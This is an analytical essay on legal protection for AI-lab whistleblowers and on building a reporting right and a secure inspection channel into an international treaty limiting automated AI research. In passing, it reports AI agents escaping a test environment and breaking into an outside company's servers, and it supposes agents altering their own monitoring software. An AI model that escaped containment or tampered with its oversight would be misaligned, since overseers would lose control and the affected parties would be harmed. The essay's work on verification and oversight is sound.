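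Defence contractors are an exception. The law already protects their employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. OpenAI, Google and xAI all won Pentagon contracts in 2025. On 21 May 2026 the Senate voted to strengthen that law with a bill, reproduced in the Congressional Record (2026), that is meant to protect contractors' employees when a federal official orders the reprisal against them.

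The engineer might also go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if the company misled its investors. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, explains that an SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a report to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. But awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, and the agency has put less effort into enforcing the rule on confidentiality agreements. On AI, it has focused on fraud against investors, typically by companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. The engineer's company has instead understated its AI's abilities, and would face a fraud case only if the truth would have mattered to investors.

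Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to close the gap in federal law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes its main provisions. The bill would protect employees who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses through which a foreign state could steal a model. No contract could waive these rights. According to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employee could complain to the Department of Labor, sue in federal court if the department did not act, and win reinstatement and double back pay.

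The bill would only partly help the engineer. Understating the amount of automation is not in itself a danger, so the engineer would have to show that the automation is dangerous and that the company has not dealt with the danger. The feared feedback loop is still a prediction, and Bullock and Arnold expect that reports of "highly speculative future harms" will probably not be protected. An engineer who had seen agents change their own monitoring software would have a much stronger case than one who had only counted the experiments that agents ran.

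The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, with six cosponsors, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, usually in December. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of becoming law, and preferred the new version because it covers contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions. None of these proposals had become law by late August.

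*AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders, proposes that Congress add protection for public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Bullock and Arnold defend the narrower list of recipients, arguing that a law without such limits might let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor with impunity.

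### Europe

European law protects more people and gives them more choice about where to report. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers anyone who learns of a breach of listed EU laws through their work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. It also protects relatives who might face retaliation. LawAI regrets that California did not do the same, since couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI. An employee can report directly to a public authority, and can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public interest is in imminent danger. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of the largest models, opened an online tool for reporting them in November 2025.

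As in California, what the engineer may report depends on whether the company has broken a rule. The AI Act doesn't require companies to declare how much of their research is automated, but it requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those that arise during development. The Commission can also demand information from them and fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the Commission asked how the company used agents in research and the company understated their use, the engineer could report a clear breach. If the company had misled only journalists, the engineer would need to show that it had neglected a systemic risk. The company might answer that the Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market.

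The directive also protects an employee in Dublin much more than one in San Francisco, because each EU country puts it into its own employment law. Anyone can send the AI Office a report, but a California employee fired afterwards would probably have to contest the dismissal under American law.

### Could the report go to a foreign government?

Laboratory employees in the United States would almost certainly have no legal protection if they reported to an international inspectorate. California's SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company. New York's list of public bodies includes only American ones. California's general whistleblower law refers to "a government or law enforcement agency" without specifying which country's, but it protects reports about breaches of federal, state and local law, so a breach of an international agreement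 would count only if American law had made it illegal. None of these laws mentions an international inspectorate, so a treaty would have to protect reports to one.

The engineer might also commit a crime. Federal law gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials. Passing on a stolen trade secret, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, is economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison. Passing it to an international body could still be the ordinary offence of stealing trade secrets.

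The mere fact that agents run most of the research may not be a trade secret. A trade secret must have economic value because competitors do not know it, and Anthropic publishes its own estimate of how much of its research Claude leads. But a foreign verifier would want proof, such as logs, code or experimental plans, which trade-secret law protects.

Export controls create a similar problem. They cover technical information needed to develop or produce controlled goods, and sharing it with a foreign national counts as an export even if both people are in California. Saying that a team has shrunk from 40 people to five would not reveal such information, but explaining how the agents train a new model might. The espionage statutes apply to information about national defence, so they mainly threaten employees of laboratories that do military or classified work. Delivering such information to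 a foreign government can carry a life sentence.

The EU directive comes closest to allowing reports across borders. It makes it lawful to disclose a trade secret if the employee had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to reveal a breach. An employee in an American company's Dublin office could therefore tell European regulators about research that the company directs from California, if that research broke EU law. The directive would not protect the same employee for a report to the Chinese government.

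### Agreements that keep people quiet

Many employees have also signed contracts that limit what they can say. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to reveal the company's information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticize it, even when citing facts that are already public.

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign both, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* gives the campaigners' account. Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting at OpenAI, refused to sign in 2024, risking shares that news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's wealth. The agreement also barred people from mentioning that it existed. Over 500 people may have signed, yet the public learned of the terms only after Kokotajlo refused them. A verifier could face the same secrecy, because an employee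 under such an agreement cannot explain why they are unwilling to talk.

After the news site Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known that the company could take back shares. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the terms. OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's shares, dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it. Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements and said it would not enforce the old ones.

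On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, create anonymous reporting channels, support open criticism, and not punish staff who share confidential information about risks. They also objected that whistleblower law protects reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's employee agreements had broken federal whistleblower rules. Nobody has disclosed whether the agency acted on the complaint.

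Google DeepMind had a similar dispute in November 2026. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which relies on Washington Post reporting, describes a non-disparagement clause that still applies after employees leave. Staff petitioned managers to remove it. Google replied that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees. It has begun to leave the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which also draws on the Post, reports that dozens of employees joined a discussion group about the clause. One anonymous employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

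SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make contracts that prevent covered employees from making the reports it protects. British law, which governs DeepMind's London staff, voids any clause that would block a legally protected disclosure. Both leave companies free to restrict other speech. Our engineer could probably ignore a contract's limits on speech when writing to the Attorney General about a breach of SB 53, but not when telling a journalist that people no longer do the research. Bullock and Arnold add that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even if the company would lose.

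### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Employees can also lose their jobs over conversations they believed were part of their work. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

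The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter disputing this. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in after its agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep AI systems monitorable and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, adds that Wang had opened an executive's email by accident and reported the mistake within minutes. All three commentators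 support AI whistleblowers.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has published no evidence for this, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even if the researchers' account is right, SB 53 would probably not have protected their conversations with METR, because outside evaluators are not among the recipients it covers. LawAI also notes that the law does not protect evaluators themselves from retaliation.

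The episode matters for verification because METR, much like a treaty inspector, was an outsider that worked with the company's agreement and depended on staff speaking frankly. Two days before the dismissals, by Koch's account, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing the company to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The researchers said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly. Anyone at OpenAI whom an inspector interviewed would probably remember the dismissals.

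A dispute from January 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish a company's motive. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. A law like SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the company, but only once the employee has shown that a protected report contributed to the decision.

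### Do staff trust the internal channels?

Most of these laws also protect reports made inside the company, and SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for them. The developer must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports with its directors every quarter, except with any director whom a report accuses.

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline in April 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns in October. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI objects that the promise may not be legally binding and that the policy does not clearly separate investigators from the company's lawyers and executives. By January 2026 no other major AI company had published its full policy. The Future of Life Institute, another campaigning organisation, compiles the AI Safety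 Index, which gave Anthropic ten out of ten for stating that its agreements cannot block safety reports. OpenAI and Google received seven, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received zero.

These scores measure what companies have published, but the behaviour of insiders gives some indication of what staff believe. Four of the 13 people who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 still worked at OpenAI. All four signed anonymously, two months after the company opened its anonymous hotline.

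## Writing a right to report into a treaty

An engineer who tells a foreign inspectorate what a laboratory is doing has no legal protection today and may be committing a crime. A treaty could change that if its signatories agreed to change their own laws. Disarmament writers began drafting such clauses in the 1950s, when people feared hidden bombs, and MIRI's researchers included one in their 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence.

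### Inspection by the people

In the late 1950s Lewis Bohn, who wrote on the subject for the RAND Corporation, and Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, separately proposed that ordinary people should report their governments' violations to an international authority. The idea became known as inspection by the people. Bansak (2012) quotes Melman's main argument that a major violation would need so many people that a leak from any one of them could foil it.

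Portnoy (1971) reviewed these proposals a decade later in *Arms Control Procedure* and concluded that, for such a system to work, enough people must be willing to report, they must have a safe way to do it, they must learn of violations and recognise them, and the authority must be able to check their reports. Portnoy expected willingness to be the hardest to secure. Most of the early drafts tried to create it with legal duties, money or the offer of refuge.

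Bohn would have required every government to make it a crime to break the agreement or to keep information about a violation from the international inspectors. Failing to publicise these laws would itself be a major violation. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, went further in *World Peace Through World Law*, their proposed revision of the United Nations Charter. Under the clauses reprinted in Rotblat's *Societal Verification* (1993), anyone with information about a violation would have to report it immediately to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and giving them and their families asylum, and no nation could penalise them, directly or indirectly.

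In his 1961 story *The Voice of the Dolphins*, the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that the accused government pay the informant a tax-free reward of $1 million, which it would get back if the information turned out to be wrong. He also imagined offices where an informant could bring their family, make a statement and receive asylum. Portnoy doubted that either promise could be kept, because a hostile government could block the payment and stop the family from leaving.

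In September 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would let his whole population report violations to an international agency. Khrushchev said that he accepted the proposal and would sign it at any time, but nothing came of it. Reconnaissance satellites soon let each superpower look for missiles without permission, and interest in informants faded.

Joseph Rotblat, a Manhattan Project physicist who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, revived the proposal after the Cold War as "societal verification". He argued that verification that is 90% to 95% effective is good enough for most weapons, but not for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, because a state that hid even a few bombs could blackmail everyone else. Citizens would have to make up the difference by reporting violations. Rotblat argued that the treaty should therefore require countries to make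 reporting a right and a civic duty in national law, so that telling an international body about a violation would no longer count as treason.

Whether this would work depends on how many people a violation needs. Rotblat thought a secret nuclear arsenal would always involve many specialists. Portnoy thought this was true of a treaty that allowed each side more than a thousand missiles, since a cheat would need help from thousands of people to gain a real advantage. But a few scientists and politicians might evade a total ban with three or four warheads small enough for suitcases. Fully automated AI research is closer to the second case, since by definition it needs hardly any people.

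Rotblat wanted every future treaty to include a reporting clause. Supporters had drafted a "Rotblat clause" for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by the time states negotiated the treaty in 2017. The states did not agree to the clause, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a workshop at Princeton University.

### The 1958 poll

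Advocates of inspection by the people had some evidence that the public would cooperate. In 1958 the American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates polled people in the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and India. A clear majority in every country favoured making it a citizen's duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons, and at least half said they would report such attempts themselves. The share who said they would report was 84% among scientists and engineers and 69% among everyone else. Rotblat concluded that scientists and engineers were the key group.

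But scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5% of the people polled. If the six samples totaled 5,000 people, to take an illustrative figure, 75 of them would have been scientists and engineers, and the margin of error on the 84% would be about plus or minus eight percentage points. The 15-point gap would probably remain, but its exact size would be uncertain. The poll also covered scientists in general and did not single out those who worked on weapons, who would have to report their own employers.

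The question was also weak because it asked whether respondents would report "someone" in their country who was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons. As Portnoy points out, many people may have pictured a criminal gang and not their own government. A 1964 survey in Norway also found overwhelming support, but neither survey asked anyone who had something to lose by reporting.

If people did what they told the poll, and 69% of those who knew of a violation reported it, a secret shared by five people would come out more than 99% of the time. Grimes's yearly estimates from real scandals were thousands of times lower. The comparison is a little unfair, because the poll's question assumed that there was an international office to report to, and Grimes's insiders had none. Still, people answering the poll at their door did not risk their jobs or prison by saying they would report a violation.

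The poll is better evidence of what people thought was right. It suggests that a government could have signed a reporting clause in 1958 without outraging its voters, at least in those six countries. All six were democracies, and Rotblat acknowledged the general view that reporting would fail outside democracies, though he did not entirely share it.

### Sovereignty, loyalty and secrets

Many governments would see a reporting clause as interference, because it dictates part of their criminal codes. Rotblat replied that states give up some sovereignty in every treaty, and that even the British Parliament had accepted that European Community law took precedence over its own. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, because it obliges its members to make it a crime for their citizens to make such weapons. Governments are likely to resist a reporting clause more, though, because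 it would take away some of their power to punish people, whereas those laws add to it.

As a compromise, Portnoy suggested letting each government veto the authority's broadcasts, since informants need to be able to reach the authority but the authority does not need to address the public freely. This might have reassured a Soviet official worried about Western propaganda. It would do less for the critics in Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim's *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, a debate among writers from Malaysia, India and Egypt. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan argued that many people in developing countries regard arms control as a tool of Western domination, and that their leaders would think it illegitimate to enlist citizens as monitors for an outside agency. The Malaysian contributor, Jamal Khaer Ibrahim, doubted that Rotblat's legal duty could overcome such cynicism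 on its own.

Loyalty can discourage people from reporting even where the law permits it. Rotblat compared reluctant informants to children who refuse to tell on a brother or sister, and hoped that legalisation and education would build a wider "loyalty to mankind". Portnoy was less hopeful about legal duties, and expected most people to do nothing if the law required them to report but their government plainly wanted silence. Portnoy thought people were more likely to report if they believed the agreement kept them safe, and wanted governments to explain its benefits publicly. A government that has spent years praising a treaty would also find it harder to recruit staff to break it.

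State secrets are a harder problem. *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), a Nuclear Threat Initiative report by a group of American officials and technical experts, points out that most countries would treat a report of a violation as espionage or treason. Russia's 2012 treason law covers help to an international organisation that acts against the country's security. China's definition of state secrets includes scientific and technological secrets. The Nuclear Threat Initiative concluded that whistleblower protection would have to exclude anyone who disclosed classified information, since governments would never accept a rule that undercut their right to keep military secrets.

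In a nuclear treaty, excluding classified information would leave very little to protect, because a hidden weapons programme is bound to be classified. Much AI research takes place in private companies and is not classified, so most of their engineers would keep their protection. But a government could remove it by classifying a laboratory's work, and would have the strongest reason to do so just before breaking the treaty. Negotiators might settle on a narrower exclusion that lets an engineer reveal that a prohibited project exists and where it is, but not how its models work.

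The early writers also worried about false reports, and that a government might flood the system with them to discredit it. Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports, though this would exclude the people with the best reasons to hide their names. He would also have punished deliberate lies, and he thought large rewards might tempt people to invent violations.

### Phones instead of informants

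Around 2012, smartphones and social media revived the idea again, in a form that required less of citizens. Rose Gottemoeller, then the acting US Under Secretary of State for arms control, gave a lecture in Rotblat's memory, *New Partnerships for Combating the Threat of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Gottemoeller, 2012). One of her examples was the motion sensor in a phone or tablet. If thousands of devices shook at the same moment, they might reveal an illegal nuclear test without their owners having to denounce anybody.

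Nuclear Threat Initiative experts adopted this version and dropped the older one. Their definition of societal verification covers information that individuals and expert communities generate, but excludes "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies". They were cautious even about the new version, because people online had wrongly identified several suspects after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

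Others doubted that phones made reporting safer. Bryan Lee, a nonproliferation specialist, argued in WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media* that posts are not anonymous and that states control the gateways to the internet. Lee preferred to enlist selected experts. Specialist groups that study satellite images have done much of the work. Participants in the Princeton workshop discussed a bias in this coverage, since most of the groups are American or Western European and tend to examine countries that Western governments already suspect.

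Phones and satellites can detect a tremor or a new building, but not whether a person or an AI system chose an experiment. A treaty on AI research automation would therefore need protected testimony from insiders, the part of the tradition that the revival left out.

### The 2025 draft, clause by clause

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with an Executive Council that at first has only those two members, and a technical body to coordinate inspections. One of the four paragraphs in Article X, which deals with information, is about whistleblowers.

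The treaty paragraph would protect employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with relevant information, as long as they acted in good faith and their information was credible. It would also protect relatives and close associates who helped them or were at risk. They could report actual, attempted or planned violations, such as concealed chips, prohibited research or false declarations, as well as any other activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction, even if the agreement does not forbid it.

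The article's most demanding provision for the American and Chinese governments would let whistleblowers report to the coalition or to any of its member states. A researcher in Beijing could therefore go straight to the American government, and an engineer in San Francisco to the Chinese government, and the treaty would protect them both.

The next clause forbids retaliation and obliges states to prevent it, including by private employers. Forbidden acts include dismissal, blacklisting, loss of benefits, criminal charges, cancelled visas and restrictions on movement. Any contract that limits protected disclosures would be void, which would have covered the agreements that OpenAI's departing staff used to sign. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty, and the Executive Council could respond with extra monitoring or a call for sanctions.

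However, the Council acts by consensus, so if China imprisoned a Chinese whistleblower, it could probably block any finding against itself, and the United States could do the same for an American. Challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that a credible report is supposed to trigger, also need consensus. A state must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's approval, but the accused state can block that approval. A report would still have some effect, because other states would know what it contained and the draft lets them act alone in an emergency.

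A third clause provides secure channels, with anonymity for those who want it, and makes it a violation to reveal a whistleblower's identity unless strictly necessary. This conflicts with the article's final paragraph, which requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, that would send a Chinese researcher's report to the Chinese government. Even with the name removed, the details might show who wrote it. The draft has no rule for resolving the conflict. The obvious fix is to exempt whistleblowers' reports from the sharing rule, at least when the accused state would receive them.

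Under the last clause, states would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, travel documents and safe transit. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents a 1949 American law that let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 American law that set aside up to 750 visas for former Soviet scientists with knowledge of weapons and other advanced technology. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but it might need a supplement to make clear that AI whistleblowers qualify. The precedents all concern people the host country wanted, and none of them helped anyone cross a border that their own government had closed to them, which was Portnoy's objection to Szilard.

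The table compares the draft's terms with two of the older proposals.

| Term | Clark and Sohn (1960 edition) | Rotblat (1993) | Scher and colleagues (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is protected | Any person or organisation that informs the UN | Citizens of the states in the treaty | Anyone with relevant information, plus family and close associates |
| What they may report | Violations of the disarmament rules | Attempts to violate a ban on nuclear weapons | Actual, attempted or planned violations, and other extinction risks |
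| Duty to report | Yes, immediately | Yes, in national law | None |
| Rewards | Yes, under UN rules | Expenses; anything more is debatable | None specified |
| Asylum | Yes, with family | Not among his own proposals | Yes, with family |
| Duties on states | Do not penalise informants | Pass laws that make reporting a right and a duty | Prevent retaliation, void gagging contracts, open channels, grant asylum |

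The 2025 draft imposes much greater obligations on states than the older texts did, but none on individuals. Leaving out a duty to report helps people who delay, because if silence were a crime, an engineer who had kept quiet for a year could not come forward without confessing to it. But a duty would help some people, who could tell colleagues that the law had left them no choice. Portnoy thought a duty would probably not produce much cooperation.

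The draft promises "incentives" without specifying any. In their notes, Scher and colleagues say that states could pay whistleblowers, but that this might look like paying citizens to defect. Szilard's scheme would avoid that appearance because the accused government would pay, but it would require that government to pay while denying any wrongdoing.

### Contacts and interviews under Article IX

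Article X relies on people to come forward, but under Article IX officials could approach them. Each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers who work close to forbidden topics, explain the rules to them and punish violations. The agency would also receive reports from researchers who accidentally discover something forbidden, and share those reports with the coalition. This gives a worried scientist an innocent reason to contact the agency. But because it also imposes penalties, a scientist unsure whether an experiment was legal might hesitate to ask.

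The international measures include interviews by American and Chinese officials, checks on where researchers work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues point to International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who may interview operators when looking for undeclared nuclear material. Under the draft, though, interviews are only one of the methods the coalition "could" use. Nobody would have to answer questions, and the researcher's own state could oversee the interview.

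The list of people to interview is also limited to researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas. It leaves out other useful witnesses, such as accountants and the staff who allocate computing power, though they could still come forward under Article X.

Article X also may not protect everyone who gives an interview. A researcher who tells inspectors about a hidden cluster is clearly a whistleblower, but the article covers information about violations, so it may not protect a researcher who unknowingly gives a figure that contradicts a declaration. The simplest solution would be to protect all truthful answers to inspectors, whether or not they reveal a violation.

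### When the violation is a matter of degree

The draft would need larger changes to serve a treaty on AI research automation. The draft forbids certain kinds of research, such as finding better ways to train general-purpose models, whether people or AI systems do it. An engineer who saw AI agents doing such research could report it without counting how many people were involved. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to do research that mattered much. They warned that checking what a running model is working on would be far harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

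A treaty might instead allow AI research but limit how much of it laboratories could hand over to AI. Every leading laboratory already hands over some of its research every day. A violation would mean handing over too much, and a witness would have no object like a hidden warhead to point to.

Melman wanted the international authority to advertise in technical journals and describe the signs of a violation, such as a machine part made to unusual dimensions. A machinist could recognise the part without understanding the weapon. An AI researcher would have no comparable sign that a limit expressed as a percentage had been broken. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads relied on ratings by its own models, and no employee could have made that estimate from what they saw at work.

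Negotiators could solve part of this problem by limiting particular acts instead of a total, so that a single employee could see a breach. For example, the treaty could require a named person to choose the goal of every large training run, and a second person to read the plan and be able to explain it to an inspector. Portnoy chose a similar case in 1971, a proposed ban on missiles that carry several warheads. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile had, but the technicians who fitted them would know. Colleagues should also be free to report that an approver does not understand the plan, in case the approval is only a formality.

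The treaty should also protect reports of facts, whether or not they turn out to reveal a violation. An engineer may know that agents now choose one team's experiments, but not whether the laboratory as a whole has violated the treaty. The 2025 draft might protect employees who make mistakes in good faith, but a frightened employee would want more certainty. A list of protected facts would provide it, and might include who chose an experiment, who could have stopped it and whether inspectors saw the complete logs. Any reward would also have to be for accurate information, because Szilard's refund assumes that somebody can eventually determine whether the accusation was true.

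False declarations are already reportable under Article X, so regular declarations could be another way to make a gradual change visible. Every few months, each laboratory could declare which decisions people still make and show each team the part that describes its own work. Staff could then compare a specific statement with what they see. Californian staff often lack such a statement because companies' summaries to the state are confidential. Laboratories would object that the declarations reveal how they work, so the versions shown to staff would have to be short.

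Protection against dismissal would be harder to write. A laboratory that fires a whistleblower normally has to explain why, but one that is automating its research can say that it is dismissing researchers anyway. The treaty could put the burden of proof on the employer, much as California does. Even so, a company that cut a whole team of 40 could plausibly claim that the one person who had reported it would have lost their job anyway. Guaranteeing whistleblowers a salary for some years after a protected report, whatever the reason for their dismissal, would avoid the argument about motive.

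Article IX would also have to cover different people. It provides for interviews with people who have left forbidden research or who work in areas close to it. Under a limit on automation, the most useful witnesses would be people doing lawful AI research at declared laboratories. Inspectors would need the right to question them regularly while they work there and to find them after they leave.

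## Running a reporting channel under surveillance

Even if a treaty promises an engineer protection, the engineer still has to get a message to the inspectors. The laboratory may control the engineer's computer and office, and in some countries the state also monitors public places. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective and have strong precedent. The best-known precedents are domestic programmes, such as the SEC's, whose informants can usually write from home. Baker and colleagues considered a harder case, in which the inspected party tries to block or alter the message, and sketched a channel that might still work.

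### Why encryption is not enough

Someone who wants to contact a regulator in secret would normally use encryption. TLS, the protocol that secures most websites, scrambles a message on its way between two computers. A VPN sends it through an intermediary's server, and Tor passes it through several relays so that no single relay knows both the sender and the recipient. All three protect the message in transit, but not from a camera pointed at the screen or software on a work laptop that records keystrokes before they are encrypted.

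These tools would still suit people who aren't closely watched. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each employ around 100,000 people, far too many for inspectors to meet, and a technician there could probably use Tor at home. A researcher in a closely guarded laboratory may have no safe device at all. As a fallback for such people, Baker and colleagues suggest reporting in person by walking into a building.

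### A building that everybody visits

The verifier would control the physical security of an office near the laboratory, which employees would visit briefly. An employee who went alone and unprompted would give themselves away, so the agreement would oblige the laboratory to send relevant employees regularly, whether or not they had anything to report. Every visit would last equally long, because an unusually long one would point to an employee with a lot to report.

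Baker and colleagues leave most of the practical details open. A workable routine might go like this:

1. The verifier draws names from the staff list and gives them to the laboratory a day ahead. The laboratory doesn't choose who goes, and no employee has to ask.
2. At the door, employees hand over phones, watches and badges, and inspectors check them for recording equipment. Otherwise the employer could make everyone wear a microphone.
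3. Each employee reads the part of the laboratory's declaration that concerns their own work.
4. Each employee then spends ten minutes alone with an inspector, in a room that the laboratory can neither see into nor hear. Someone with nothing to report stays for the full ten minutes anyway.
5. The employee leaves on schedule, and the inspector stores any report separately from the list of visitors.

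The employer can still ask people afterwards what they said. But since all the visits look the same from outside, everyone can answer "nothing", and the employer has no easy way to tell who is lying.

The drawback is that, with a visit every six months, an employee who discovers a violation waits three months on average for a chance to report it. The scandals Grimes studied took much longer to come out, but three months may be slow for a laboratory that is handing its research to AI within a year.

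The routine also covers only declared laboratories. Staff of a covert project are not on any list, and would get a visit only if they also worked at a declared laboratory.

### Checking the employer's declarations

Employees can have evidence of a violation without realising it, so Baker and colleagues suggest letting them check what the laboratory has told the inspectors.

The laboratory would load its declaration, including information such as its training code and how it divides computing power between projects, onto an ordinary personal computer. The employee would read the parts that relate to their own job. A representative of the laboratory and one of the verifier would stay in the room, but neither could see the monitor or the keyboard. The laboratory could therefore be confident that the verifier had not read its private material, and the verifier would know that the employee had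 looked at the declaration without anyone from management watching the screen.

The verifier may take only a cryptographic hash from the computer. This is a short code calculated from a file, and altering even one character of the file changes the code. If the laboratory has also submitted its declarations elsewhere, for instance to devices that monitor its chips, the verifier can compare the hashes. A mismatch would reveal that the laboratory had shown its staff and the monitors different accounts.

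The same check could work for a limit on AI research automation. For example, the declaration might state that two named people choose a team's experiments and can explain each one. An engineer on that team would know if AI agents had been choosing the experiments since June, and could tell the inspector so in the private room. The check would fail if the declaration stated only that "people direct the research", because almost nothing an engineer sees could contradict that.

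If the laboratory supplied the computer, hidden software could record how long each person spent on each page. It would be safer for the verifier to supply it, let the laboratory examine it, and keep it in the building under joint guard. Employees should use it only for reading and make any reports in the private room.

### Keeping a report from becoming a theft

A laboratory whose researchers meet privately with foreign officials will worry that some researchers will hand over trade secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree in advance on what a protected report may contain. Researchers could describe a suspected violation in general terms and say where to look for evidence, but they could not include digital copies of models, data or code unless the copies stayed inside a system that keeps them confidential.

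The restriction on copying is easy to enforce, because a leading model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and a visitor who has handed over every device cannot carry it in. Written answers could be restricted further. If each visitor answered ten yes-or-no questions, 2,000 visits would produce 20,000 bits, about a page of typing.

Speech is harder to limit, because in ten minutes a person can say well over a thousand words, enough to explain a new training method. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. A yes-or-no form would prevent such leaks, but it would also prevent an engineer from explaining where an undeclared cluster is. One compromise would be to have everyone complete the form and let people use the private conversation only to expand on a "yes". The inspector would have to stop anyone who started describing how the models work.

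The laboratory also needs a way to catch an inspector who breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties agree on which questions the verifier may ask and what it may tell employees. The laboratory can then ask its staff what happened. If several report that an inspector pressed them for details of a training run, it has grounds for a complaint.

This safeguard conflicts with the secrecy of the visits, because an employer who may ask what the inspector said will be tempted to ask how the employee replied. A rule could allow questions about what the inspector said and forbid questions about the employee's replies. Nobody could enforce it inside the laboratory, but it would at least give a nervous employee a reason to refuse. The safeguard also would not catch an inspector who recruits a willing spy, since the spy would not complain.

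### What 30 whistleblowers did

A secured building is of little use if nobody wants to talk. The most relevant evidence on why people talk comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker. Baker also led the work on the secured building. They sampled cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on each, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. When the sources lacked the information, they gave a range, so "57–67%" means that 57% of cases certainly fit and another 10% might.

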